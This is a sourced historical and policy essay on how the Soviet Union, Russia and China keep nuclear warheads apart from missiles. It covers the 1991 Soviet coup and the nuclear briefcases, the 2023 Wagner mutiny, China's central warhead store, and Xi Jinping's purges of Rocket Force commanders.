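The missile forces did take custody of many Soviet warheads in the late 1960s, but the KGB need not have been involved. The early long-range missiles were on duty without warheads, which the 12th Main Directorate kept in storage. In the second half of the decade, the Soviet Union began to deploy missiles in underground silos, ready to fire at short notice. Podvig writes that the warhead units then mounted the warhead in the silo and transferred custody of the armed missile to its crew. A Western writer who heard that the missile forces had received their warheads could have assumed that the KGB had held them before.

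Other explanations for the earlier separation are mostly technical. Handler cites a Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, who said that the military stored warheads separately until it had better safeguards against accidental launches. He also cites a 1969 *Newsweek* article, which said that the Soviets kept warheads up to 50 miles from their missiles because they worried about accidents and control. Handler himself points to better missile fuel and silos and to longer naval voyages, and adds that the leadership had "perhaps" resolved some questions of political control by then. Fear of a coup may have contributed, but Barron is the only source here who makes it the main reason.

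The claim is especially doubtful for the navy. Nuclear torpedoes and the first naval missiles entered service in the late 1950s, and Podvig writes that the ship's crew took custody when the weapons went aboard. If so, the KGB held at most the warheads that stayed on land, and some naval officers had warheads and the means to fire them about ten years before the KGB supposedly gave up its monopoly.

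### The archives that could settle it

The most useful files are in Moscow. If the KGB had custody and the leadership took it away, the order should be among the papers of the Central Committee or the government. The KGB's central archive should have the staffing lists and orders for any troops it assigned to the depots. Defence ministry records would show who guarded the same depots in the 1960s. The papers from the 1958 transfer could show whether the guards changed employer along with the warheads, which the published histories don't settle.

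Some of this may also be in Kyiv. When Jones worked there, the Ukrainian KGB archive was open to researchers and held KGB orders and correspondence with the party leadership. Ukraine had 38 nuclear support sites, including Makarov-1, so any KGB guard units at these sites should have left some trace in the files. Finding none would count against Penkovsky's account, but not decisively, because the most secret units may have reported only to Moscow.

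In the United States, the full record of Penkovsky's debriefings could show how he knew about the guards and whether he ever saw them. The government has released only part of the 1965 estimate, and the withheld passages may contain more about who ran the depots.

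## How Soviet separation worked in exercises and in the coup of August 1991

By the 1970s the defence ministry held the Soviet Union's stored warheads, whoever had guarded them earlier. Saichuk describes how missile units in Ukraine and Belarus got the warheads out of storage.

In peacetime a depot could issue warheads to the troops only on a written order from the chief of the General Staff, who ranked just below the defence minister. An assembly brigade then loaded the warheads into temperature-controlled vehicles and set off in a convoy with cranes, radio vans and guards, sometimes driving 500 km. The convoy met the missile unit's transport at an agreed point, much as in Russia today. After a radio signal permitted the transfer, the warheads were fitted to the missiles.

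In a war this would have had to happen on a large scale. The Odessa Military District's forces planned to use up to 600 nuclear weapons in their first operation. The local depots held fewer, so trains would have had to bring the rest from the central stores before any convoy could leave.

### The handover in practice

Late in 1975 General Kulikov, the chief of the General Staff, visited a division of the rocket forces and told the local warhead base to deliver four warheads. He gave the order orally, and the base refused. Its head came to the command post and asked to speak to Kulikov alone, because the subject was top secret. Kulikov then withdrew the order and admitted the man was right.

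The "never" side worked about as well as one could imagine when the head of a single base turned down Kulikov, the one officer entitled to release the warheads, because he had not put the order in writing. This rule guards against a hasty command or an impostor on the telephone. But it gave no protection against Kulikov himself, who could have written the order on the spot, as could any chief of the General Staff who joined a plot.

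In the 1976 alert in Belarus, General Armenopolov demanded six warheads, and no vehicle left the park for 14 hours. This was a failure of "always", since in a war an enemy could have destroyed the warheads in their store while the crews were still dealing with flat tyres. It may also have been a failure of "never". Armenopolov commanded only one army and ranked well below the officer whose signature the rule required, yet in Saichuk's account nobody refused him for lack of a written order. The base may have treated the alert as a drill with dummy warheads, in which case the rule did not apply. If the warheads were real, flat tyres were the main thing that kept them in the depot. The army's military council punished slowness and overlooked the violations during the inspection, which gave the next base commander little reason to ask for a written order.

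Secrecy caused a warhead transfer to fail during an exercise in the Odessa district in February 1979. Planners had chosen an inconspicuous place for the missile brigade to meet the warhead convoy, and both got lost. The warhead troops had too few radios to fix the problem, and neither side heard the signal to begin the transfer in time. Afterwards, planners chose meeting places that were easier to find, such as crossroads.

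Secrecy also misled the Soviet Union's allies. Bulgarian crews trained for years to collect warheads in Mi-4 helicopters, which could not carry one. Nobody had told the crews how much a warhead weighed, and they learned of the problem almost by accident.

In 1981 the head of the 12th Main Directorate led a larger exercise, Uran-6, in which his units moved weapons by rail, road and air. The organisers concluded that the system could do its job on the whole, but that the district's mobile base now had to form up to 11 convoys and had only four suitable radio vehicles to control them. Saichuk's cases show that poor equipment and secrecy caused delays, as well as deliberate safeguards. He favours embarrassing stories, so we can't tell from his cases how often handovers failed.

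### Control moves from depots to codes

Long-range missiles had to be ready to leave their silos at short notice, with no time for a convoy to bring the warheads, so their crews already had them. To stop a crew from firing, leaders came to rely instead on coded locks and on orders that only the centre could send.

The Moscow Times' 1992 article *Whose Nuclear Button?* distinguishes authorising controls, which convey permission to launch, from enabling controls, the codes that make the missiles able to fire. The president's briefcase is an authorising control. Blair writes in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that the General Staff physically holds both the unlock codes and the launch authorisation codes.

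*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reconstruction from scarce public information, gives the likely sequence. The supreme commander first issues a preliminary command, which connects the links of the system so that a launch order can travel through it. If satellites and radars then indicate an attack, he gives the launch order. The General Staff's central command post transmits it with a code that authenticates it and the codes that release the weapons. In a first strike there is no incoming attack to trigger the warning signal, so someone at the command post has to generate it manually, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister.

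The generals could therefore block a leader who wanted to strike first on his own. The leader had weaker protection against them. The codes restrained the missile crews, but the General Staff had access to the codes and, in Blair's view, could start an attack with or without political permission. Its chief had signed for the warheads in storage, and his staff now kept the codes for the warheads on missiles.

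In the early 1980s the Soviets tested a link that would have let the political leaders fire some land-based missiles without going through the General Staff. According to Blair, they wanted it because American missiles in Western Europe might leave them too little time to respond.

### From Foros to Moscow, 18 to 22 August 1991

In August 1991 senior officials tried to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the chairman of the KGB, was the central figure (Sebestyen, 2026, *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*). Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined him. They formed an Emergency Committee and named the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, acting president.

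Nine officers had come to Crimea with Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. They worked in shifts of three from a guesthouse about 100 metres from where he was staying. Two Russian prosecutors, Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, later took the officers' testimony. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates that testimony and is the source for most of the times below.

At 16:32 on 18 August the duty officers' equipment signalled that all their lines had gone dead. The direct line to the president, 100 metres away, was dead too. They could still reach a nearby government exchange by radio telephone, and someone there told them that there was "a breakdown". About ten minutes later a KGB general fetched the senior duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Kirillov, to see General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and an active plotter. Varennikov told him that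 the lines were supposed to be off for 24 hours and that the president knew. At about 17:15 Kirillov asked the head of the KGB's bodyguard directorate what was going on and was told "None of your business".

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that connected the president to the nuclear forces. He heard about the lost link some time after 17:00, asked someone to look into it and, according to The Moscow Times, went home as usual.

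At 06:00 on 19 August Yazov told the ministry's leaders about the committee and ordered the armed forces to increased combat readiness. At 07:45 a duty officer told Boldyrev that a rockslide had cut the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the committee on the radio and drew his own conclusions. At 08:30 his superior ordered him to bring the briefcase and its crew back to Moscow, but he could not reach them until a deputy chairman of the KGB had the telephones reconnected. The officers due to relieve Kirillov's watch had no radio, television or telephone in their quarters. They learned of the coup from a transistor radio lent to them by a border guards colonel who had just turned them away from the gate.

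The duty crew left the dacha by 14:00. At 19:40 the whole group flew to Moscow in the president's aircraft with the briefcase, its memory erased, and handed it to the General Staff at the airport. Gorbachev did not have a nuclear link again until he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August.

Yazov's readiness order had effects he may not have considered. General Konstantin Kobets, who led an official inquiry, told the hearing published as *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996) that the order also reached nuclear missile submarines in the Arctic and that crews hung weapons on aircraft, though he did not say whether these were nuclear. He said commanders did not know what the alert was for, but standing plans obliged them to carry it out. After Uran-6, officers had proposed that extra warhead-transport units should mobilise at this same level of readiness.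 None of the accounts of the coup reports that warheads left a depot. Still, a plotter who held legitimate office could start the first stages of preparation with an ordinary directive.

### Could the plotters have launched?

Stepankov concluded that the briefcase had never mattered, because the top generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces all along. He argued that this was why officers at the General Staff took its loss so calmly. The evidence he gives is less clear. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system, but if so, it is hard to explain why he went home for the evening. He may have meant only the system for the president's orders. If the General Staff could still retaliate without the president, it had less reason to worry about the loss of his terminal.

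Tsypkin gives more weight to the obstacles, arguing that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the long-range weapons. After Gorbachev's briefcase went missing, operators in Moscow deactivated the two held by Yazov and by General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. Yanayev seems never to have received a briefcase, although Soviet succession rules provided for it. Only the military could activate one, and senior officers were in no hurry to do so for an acting president who was drunk throughout the coup and might soon be in prison. Tsypkin accepts that the General Staff could still have ordered a retaliatory strike.

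Blair and Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, testified to the US Senate a month after the coup. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991) reported Pavlov as saying that any launch other than retaliation needed the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff, as well as the approval of the service chiefs. Blair said that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had agreed among themselves to disobey launch orders from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on them. His later paper makes the episode sound worse, because he writes that Yazov and Moiseyev held the power to launch for three days.

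| Account | Effect of losing the president's briefcase | Main obstacle for the plotters | Who could still launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepankov, in The Moscow Times | None that mattered | None identified | Top generals of the army and the KGB |
| Tsypkin | Operators shut off the other two | Technical barriers and reluctant commanders | The General Staff, in retaliation |
| Blair and Pavlov, in the Los Angeles Times | One of three required leaders missing | Refusal by the three service chiefs | The military, in retaliation |
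| Blair's later paper | The normal chain of command broke | None identified | Yazov and Moiseyev |

Witnesses disagree about when the briefcases stopped working. Vitaly Goldanskiy, a Soviet scientist and parliamentary deputy, wrote in an article translated in JPRS's *Soviet Union Military Affairs* (1991) that officers blocked Gorbachev's on 18 August but Yazov's only on 21 August, after Yazov had flown to Crimea without its crew. If so, the defence minister had a working briefcase for nearly the whole coup. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself and made all three briefcases useless. He had a motive to say so, because early reports counted him among the plotters. The Los Angeles Times had to correct its article *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) to say that nobody had established this. Gorbachev said that Moiseyev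 had not supported the coup, but Tsypkin still wrote in 2004 that he had.

The service chiefs' refusal would have mattered most for submarines and bombers, which need crews. According to Blair, the General Staff could fire land-based missiles by remote control from its war rooms, without the rocket forces' commanders or crews. Blair also said in August 1991 that American intelligence had overheard General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the rocket forces, ordering his mobile missiles back to base. This would have signaled which side he was on to anyone watching by satellite, and perhaps to his colleagues. The missiles could still have been ready to launch after they returned, because Blair's later paper describes Russian crews keeping such missiles launch-ready in their garages.

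The commanders who opposed the coup also had trouble identifying each other, just as officers planning a coup do. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who headed the air force, recalled that at Yazov's first meeting he saw nobody he could safely tell about his doubts. On 20 August he told Yazov privately that the army was doing wrong, and he later said that he would not have left the room if Yazov had been fully committed.

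Most likely, the General Staff could have answered a foreign attack throughout the coup, and a first strike would have required the cooperation of many officers who had not joined the plot. It is not known whether Yazov and Moiseyev together could have obtained that cooperation. No account describes a plotter asking for a launch or making a nuclear threat. Yazov did not even want to use his tanks against the crowds in Moscow, and on 21 August he and his colleagues agreed to withdraw them.

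### One plot across both institutions

In August 1991 Yazov had authority over the 12th Main Directorate, the General Staff and all three services that operated long-range weapons. Kryuchkov ran the KGB, which spied on them. The KGB also provided the president's guards and telephone lines, so it could isolate Gorbachev in minutes without touching a weapon.

The two institutions had also cooperated below the top. According to *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), Pavel Grachev, who led the airborne forces, testified that he had joined KGB officials in planning sessions two weeks before the coup and on 16 August. Accounts of the coup barely mention the custodians. Yazov summoned the chiefs of the ministry's main directorates, probably including the head of the 12th, to his 06:00 meeting, but no account describes what the head of the 12th did next.

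The shorter-range weapons, whose warheads were still held separately, went untested too, and experts disagreed about how dangerous they were. Pavlov considered the Soviet Union's 15,000 tactical weapons the greater danger, because they were easier to move and had fewer locks. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, thought them less dangerous than the long-range ones because their warheads were generally not within easy reach of the launchers. Both may be right, since Pavlov's argument is mostly about theft and Sagdeyev's is about a quick launch.

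One submarine did leave port without authorisation. Early on 22 August its executive officer, who served in the Pacific Fleet, decided to put to sea in support of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who was leading the resistance. According to an article that JPRS translated, he lined up the sailors several times from 04:00 but persuaded them only when he spoke to each one separately. They sailed without a working gyrocompass until a minesweeper came after them. The article does not mention nuclear weapons aboard, but the officer needed only about two hours to win over the crew, which suggests that a large crew may not prevent a rogue act.

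The Russian leaders who followed left the nuclear command system largely unchanged but changed the institutions around the president. Tsypkin writes that Yeltsin broke up the KGB and put his bodyguards and government communications under separate agencies. Vladimir Putin later returned some services to the KGB's main successor, the FSB, but not the bodyguards or communications. Shaposhnikov, who became defence minister after the coup, stopped troops from being moved on spoken orders and required the signatures of both the commander-in-chief and the chief of the General Staff.

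### The Wagner mutiny of June 2023

The Wagner mercenaries who rebelled in June 2023 held no post in the nuclear chain, so they could not misuse an office as Yazov could. To get a warhead, they would have had to take it from the 12th Main Directorate by force or find help inside it.

The Reuters investigation *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* uses videos and interviews to trace the column that left the main advance on 24 June. The column turned east near Pavlovsk and fought Russian forces at the first village. It then drove about 90 km unhindered, passing through Buturlinovka, which has a military air base. At Talovaya, about 100 km from the Voronezh-45 warhead store, a Russian helicopter attacked the column. The mercenaries shot the helicopter down, killing both crew. A resident said the column went no further and turned back the next day.

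Those movements are well supported, but the Ukrainian intelligence chief's claim that fighters reached the store is not. An unnamed source close to the Kremlin said a Wagner group had entered "a zone of special interest" where nuclear munitions were stored, but gave no details. The White House said it could not corroborate the report and had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. Nobody has shown that the store contains the backpack-sized bombs the fighters supposedly wanted, and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists doubts that it does.

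His colleague Matt Korda said that intruders would have found the weapons incompletely assembled. To use one, they would have had to install special equipment and open its locks, and they would have needed help from someone in the directorate. This is an expert's judgement about a break-in that probably never happened, but it fits what is known of the Russian system.

The behaviour of the regular army is more worrying for a ruler. According to a Russian security source, two military formations did not act on orders to resist Wagner. Other units assumed the mercenaries were following the Kremlin's orders until Putin spoke on television, and some officers sympathised with them. If the column had gone on to Voronezh-45, the depot's own guards might have had to hold it off for some time with little help.

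## Party command and central warhead storage in China

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, directly commands China's Rocket Force, the land-based missile service known as the Second Artillery until 2016. China stores nearly all of its nuclear warheads away from the missiles, many of them in a mountain depot that the missile brigades do not run. This keeps the warheads from the brigades that would fire them, but the depot has belonged to the missile force since 1980, so one general commands both the depot and the brigades.

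### Command from Beijing

In 1967, a year after the Second Artillery was founded, the Commission issued regulations that put the force's development, deployments, manoeuvres and operations under its direct control. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019) traces the present system to these rules. The rules set a chain of command from the Commission to the force's headquarters, then to a missile base and down to a battalion. The Commission commands the army, navy and air force through regional headquarters, called Military Regions until the reforms of 2015–16 and Theater Commands since. Those headquarters can also direct some conventional missile units, but only the Commission can give orders to nuclear ones.

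At first the force could not do everything the rules required. The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies inside the party and state, delayed work on its communications. The force could not launch independently of the rest of the military until 1984.

The Central Military Commission's direct command of the missile force protects a ruler against regional strongmen, but not against a plotter on the Commission itself. A provincial general may command most of the soldiers near a missile brigade, but he has no authority to give the brigade orders. According to Mark Stokes, in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), the missile force's chain of command also bypassed the General Staff Department, whose Soviet counterpart signed for the stored warheads and kept the launch codes.

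Accounts differ slightly on who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Cunningham writes that the Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, must both authorise an alert or a launch. The Washington Times (2024), summarising a study from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, reports that the Commission alone has this authority and that its chairman, Xi Jinping, makes the final decision. Since Xi heads both bodies, the difference would matter mainly if they disagreed or if someone removed him.

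Orders probably travel from the Commission's command centre to Rocket Force headquarters and then down through the bases. An automated network also lets headquarters skip levels and reach a brigade or a single launch company directly. Distant commanders can watch a missile crew's preparations by live video, which makes it harder for a base commander to act unnoticed. But a plotter who controlled the headquarters could use the same network to bypass officers who might refuse him. Blair thought such officers were an important obstacle in the Soviet coup of 1991.

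### Commander and commissar

Larger Chinese military units have two heads of roughly equal rank. The commander directs training and operations, while the political commissar oversees party organisation, personnel and loyalty. Both belong to the party committee that takes the unit's main decisions. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) recounts that the commissar, rather than the commander, spoke at the inauguration of the Information Support Force, which runs military networks. He promised that the force would obey the party and Xi and "never betray" their trust. The warhead store also had a commissar, Yao Shumei, who served from its early years until the missile force took it over.

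A commander who joined a plot would need the help or silence of his commissar, who reports to the party separately. As with two warhead custodians, the protection depends on how independently the two men decide. They work side by side, and their careers often depend on the same superiors. The authorities removed the Rocket Force's commander and commissar together in 2023, which suggests that neither had been much of a check on the other.

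The commissar is also loyal to whoever controls the party. During the Cultural Revolution, Stokes writes, commissars did much to carry Mao's campaign into the armed forces, so they spread disorder that came from the top. Cunningham describes the launch chain without giving the commissar a separate role, and it is not publicly known whether a nuclear order needs his signature.

### From the central store to the brigade

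A Rocket Force "base" is a large command with units spread across a region. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists nine. Bases 61 to 66 operate missiles, with six to eight brigades each, and Base 67 looks after the central warhead stockpile. The other two handle infrastructure and, probably, training and tests. Base 67 has the same rank as the missile bases, so its commander does not answer to any of the commanders he supplies with warheads.

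Matthew Bruzzese's March 2026 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute describes how warheads move through this organisation, and Kristensen and colleagues draw on it. The rough sequence below combines his report with Stokes's older account, and several of its links are inferences.

1. Base 67 stores and services warheads in the Qinling mountains of central China. Its engineers check components for reliability, and it trains the people who handle warheads elsewhere.
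2. When the leadership raises the alert level, a transport regiment belonging to Base 67 takes warheads to the regional missile bases, which already hold some of their own.
3. At each regional base an "equipment inspection" unit takes over. Despite the name, it stores, manages and moves the warheads for all the brigades in the area.
4. The inspection unit arranges the transfer to a brigade with the base's logistical support regiments, which may do the actual hauling by rail and road.
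5. For most brigades, mating probably takes place at the base level. At the three new fields of missile silos, the brigade's own personnel probably do it on site.

A Chinese silo brigade that attaches the warheads to its missiles itself gets custody of them one step earlier than a Russian missile unit, which relies on the 12th Main Directorate to attach them.

The organisation chart also shows how far up a plotter would have to be to command both halves of a weapon.

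| Where the warhead is | Who has custody | Lowest officer who commands both warhead and missile |
|---|---|---|
| Central store | Base 67 | Commander of the Rocket Force |
| Regional store | The missile base's inspection unit | Commander of that missile base |
| On the missile | The missile brigade | Commander of that brigade |

The closer warheads are kept to their missiles, the lower the rank at which one officer has both. A state can therefore weaken separation by keeping more warheads in regional stores, even if it mates none of them to missiles. Stokes thought in 2013 that each regional store held only a handful of warheads for any length of time. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear how many are at the bases and brigades now.

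The chart does not show an important restraint on releasing warheads. Stokes describes the central store as still acting for the Commission after it joined the missile force, and Cunningham writes that warheads may leave it only when the Commission and the Politburo order a higher alert. A Rocket Force commander who wanted warheads for himself would have to forge such an order or persuade the head of Base 67 to release them without one. No Chinese case resembling the Soviet base head's refusal of General Kulikov has become public.

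Analysts describe six stages of alert. The first is the everyday state, and the next two bring the missile bases to maximum readiness. The fourth gives designated base commanders the authority to launch once a formal order arrives from the Commission. The fifth is a preparatory order with precise timing, and the sixth is the launch order. Cunningham describes only three levels, with warheads and missiles kept apart at the lowest.

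Storing warheads apart from missiles has made the missile crews worse at their job. In 1991 the missile force's own analysts complained that launch battalions had too little training with live warheads and that few of the engineers responsible for the stockpile had ever inspected one. The system also depends on moving warheads by rail and road, and Stokes considers them most exposed to theft or accident in transit.

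### How the missile force got the store

China's warhead storage unit is older than the missile force it supplies. The unit that became Base 67, then called 22 Base, dates from 1958, when it came directly under the Central Military Commission. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and set up its missile force, the Second Artillery, only in 1966. Central storage therefore did not initially require taking warheads away from an existing missile force.

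Accounts disagree about what came next. Bruzzese writes that the store passed from the Commission to the Second Artillery in 1980. Stokes writes that the defence ministry's science side, the National Defence Science and Technology Commission, ran it from 1965 and that the transfer came in 1979. Who ran the store before the transfer matters more than the one-year difference in dates, since a science bureaucracy would have had its own chiefs and interests. In both accounts, though, the custodian was outside the missile force for that force's first thirteen or fourteen years.

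Since then, the barrier has been between units of one service, an arrangement China has kept for more than forty years. If Handler is right, the Soviet Union had the same arrangement for fifteen years.

### Nuclear sites in the Cultural Revolution

The argument that China separates its warheads for fear of internal enemies relies heavily on events between 1966 and 1969. The danger in those years was real, but the Stimson Center, an American think tank, overstated it when it introduced Stokes's research by saying that China "nearly lost control of its nuclear arsenal".

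In September 1966 the engineers at the main warhead factory, near the first storage tunnel in the western province of Qinghai, split into rival factions. In January 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew set out to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of the weapons programme, had the group intercepted. The next month Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nur test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution. On 23 February soldiers in Qinghai's capital stormed a newspaper building that radicals had occupied, killing 169 civilians. Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province on 5 March, and the army took over the warhead factory.

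None of the accounts reports that anyone stole or seized a warhead. The programme was orderly enough to test China's first hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

Stokes also suggests that radicals inspired a risky test in October 1966, when the Second Artillery fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, and that the test looked unauthorised to some. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, rejects this convincingly. Zhou chaired the meeting that decided on the test in March 1966, before the factory split, and Mao approved it. The only source for the claim is an excerpt from Nie's memoirs, which describes a careful process of authorisation. Officials were actually worried that Red Guards, who were commandeering trains all over China, would seize the train carrying the warhead to the test site, and the factory's leaders appealed to Zhou to stop them. Kulacki warns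 that official Chinese histories are also open to question, but they are much better evidence on this episode than a misreading of Nie's memoirs.

His correction means that a mob or faction getting hold of a warhead in transit was a greater danger than missile officers firing one on their own. A locked central store does little to protect warheads while they are being moved.

Soon after the killings in Qinghai, leaders in Beijing ordered preparations to move warhead production and storage further into the interior, and by 1969 the store was moving to the Qinling mountains. Stokes lists several possible reasons for the move and says the records are too limited to choose between them. Leaders may have feared disorder, which fits the timing. The area was also farther from the Soviet border, surveyors had identified it as a possible site in 1958, and the growing missile force may have needed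 more room. The border fighting of 1969 came too late to explain preparations that began in 1967, although relations with Moscow had been bad for years.

The episode closest to a coup came in October 1969. Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, cited a possible Soviet attack and put the whole military on alert, apparently without Mao's approval. Stokes writes that Mao was furious and that the order was seen as "tantamount to a coup". The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai say the order explicitly included the nuclear missile units, which would make it the only time China is known to have alerted them. Cunningham cautions that there is little reliable information about this. She cites Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, who points out that China's missiles at the time could not reach a Soviet city.

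If Lin's alert order did reach the missile units, the 1967 regulations had not stopped it. Lin was running the armed forces for Mao, so a chain of command that bypassed the military regions put the missiles more directly under his command. Yazov's readiness order in 1991 worked in much the same way. There is no report that Lin's alert brought any warheads out of storage.

### Why China keeps them apart

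Fear of disorder is one explanation for China's central storage, but there are several more ordinary ones, including poverty. According to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026), Mao thought there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". A country with few warheads and specialists economizes on both by keeping them in one place.

Another reason for separate storage is that China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and colleagues argue that an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to mate the warheads to the missiles, and that some missiles hidden in mountain tunnels would survive anyway. For a government that believes this, separate storage has few disadvantages. India, which also adopted no first use, kept its warheads apart too.

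Safety was another reason for physical separation, which until the 1990s was China's main protection against accidental or unauthorised launches. But according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*, American scientists who visited Chinese nuclear facilities found that neither safety nor weapons security was a high priority, and that the Chinese relied on "politically reliable" guards.

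Cunningham offers the best evidence that political control is also a reason for China's separate storage of warheads. Chinese scientists asked the United States for help with use-control locks in the 1990s, did not get it, and probably developed their own or turned to Russia. She argues that such locks made separate storage redundant, yet China kept warheads separate even though this makes the force easier to destroy in a first strike. She has also found no evidence of predelegation. Chinese leaders thus chose control over survivability where the two conflicted. The argument is a little weaker than it sounds, because very little is known about the locks and a cautious government might want both safeguards.

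China's policy of retaliation probably made it acceptable to store warheads separately, and the party's insistence on control helps explain why the practice lasted. Of these explanations, a specific fear of coups by missile officers has the least support. Stokes writes that Zhou and Nie protected the store during the Cultural Revolution by isolating it from the rest of the military, including the Second Artillery. But a decade later, with Lin's alert still well within memory, the Commission gave the store to the Second Artillery.

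### Silos and launch on warning

A force that plans to launch on warning has about half an hour at most to react to incoming intercontinental missiles, so its warheads must already be on its own missiles, at least during a crisis.

China is building the missile silos and warning systems that such a posture requires. It has built three silo fields in the north, with a total of 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. In 2019 Cunningham expected a space-based warning system to be about ten years away, but by early 2025 the Pentagon thought China probably had five early-warning satellites in orbit.

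Analysts disagree about how far the change has gone. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, in an October 2024 assessment that Erickson (2024) reproduces, states that China "is implementing" launch on warning and probably wants to keep at least part of its force, especially the silo units, in that posture. Kristensen and colleagues think the same evidence could mean that the force is learning to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. In that case, China could still keep warheads separate in peacetime, storing them near the silos and mounting them on missiles when tension rises. China stated in April 2026 that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" until the Commission raises it, which could mean either that a few units have warheads installed or that the warheads are stored nearby.

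In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and had deployed "perhaps up to 34" of them, about one in eighteen, with operational forces. The estimate relies partly on Pentagon reports that a few mobile battalions may arm their missiles during exercises, and partly on private remarks by American officials that a submarine on patrol may carry armed missiles. Kristensen (2026) gives the same number in the notes to the *Chinese nuclear weapons* estimate, with "considerable uncertainty". The two publications share lead authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

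The silos could change the number a great deal. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images from several companies and found no widespread loading, though they accept that it could have gone unseen. They can reach the Pentagon's total for the stockpile only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. But even if those warheads exist, China may be keeping them in storage, and a missile in a silo may have no warhead on it.

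Central storage is harder to apply to submarines, because a crew at sea cannot collect its warheads when a crisis begins. Officers can deliver orders in person to a land unit that loses contact with its superiors, but not to a submerged submarine. Cunningham thinks Chinese leaders may therefore consider predelegation, which would give commanders advance authority to launch. The navy's role in handling the warheads is unclear.

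Training units to survive an attack loosens control on land too. The Rocket Force teaches some soldiers each other's jobs, so that the driver of a launch vehicle can also fire its missile. This helps a unit that has taken casualties, but it also reduces the number of people whose cooperation a rogue officer would need. In an exercise in November 2021, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion's commander ordered an immediate launch. Chinese reports did not say whether the battalion's role was nuclear or conventional.

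Distrust of the military may be slowing the change. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purge of senior officers, including the leaders of the Rocket Force, makes him unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times.

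## Purging the commanders of China's Rocket Force

A ruler who distrusts a missile commander can keep warheads away from him or replace him, and China does both. It keeps most of its warheads in central storage in peacetime, and since 2023 Xi Jinping has purged all four officers who led the Rocket Force between 2016 and 2025. The repeated purges may mean that storage alone does not protect Xi well enough.

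### The removals of 2023

On 31 July 2023 Xi gave the Rocket Force a new commander and a new political commissar. The outgoing commander, Li Yuchao, was a career missile officer. His replacement, Wang Houbin, had been a deputy commander of the navy, and the new commissar, Xu Xisheng, came from the air force. The government did not say why it had replaced Li and his commissar, Xu Zhongbo, or what had happened to them.

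A hint had come five days earlier, when the Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons for the armed forces, asked for tips about corrupt procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run that department from September 2017 until 2022 and became defence minister in March 2023. He disappeared from public view at the end of August and lost his post in October.

In December the national legislature expelled nine generals, including Li Yuchao and the previous Rocket Force commander, Zhou Yaning. The same week, the state's main advisory body dropped three arms-industry executives, two of them from the state groups that build China's missiles. In June 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, who had been the Rocket Force's first commander and then defence minister before Li. China announced death sentences for both former ministers in May 2026, Wei for taking bribes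 and Li for taking and offering them, according to Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026). (Chinese courts often suspend death sentences for corruption and later commute them to imprisonment.)

| Rocket Force commander | In office | Came from | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Fenghe | Until 2017 | Missile force | The party expelled him in June 2024; he received a death sentence in May 2026 |
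| Zhou Yaning | 2017–2022 | Missile force | The legislature expelled him in December 2023 |
| Li Yuchao | 2022–2023 | Missile force | Xi replaced him in July 2023; the party later expelled him |
| Wang Houbin | 2023–2025 | Navy | The party expelled him in October 2025 |

### From the Rocket Force to the Commission

The Central Military Commission had seven members after the party congress of 2022, including Xi. Li Shangfu was the first to be removed. The party suspended Miao Hua, who oversaw political work and senior promotions, in November 2024. On 17 October 2025 it announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including Miao and He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission. Another was Wang Houbin, the outsider whom Xi had put in charge of the Rocket Force little more than two years earlier.

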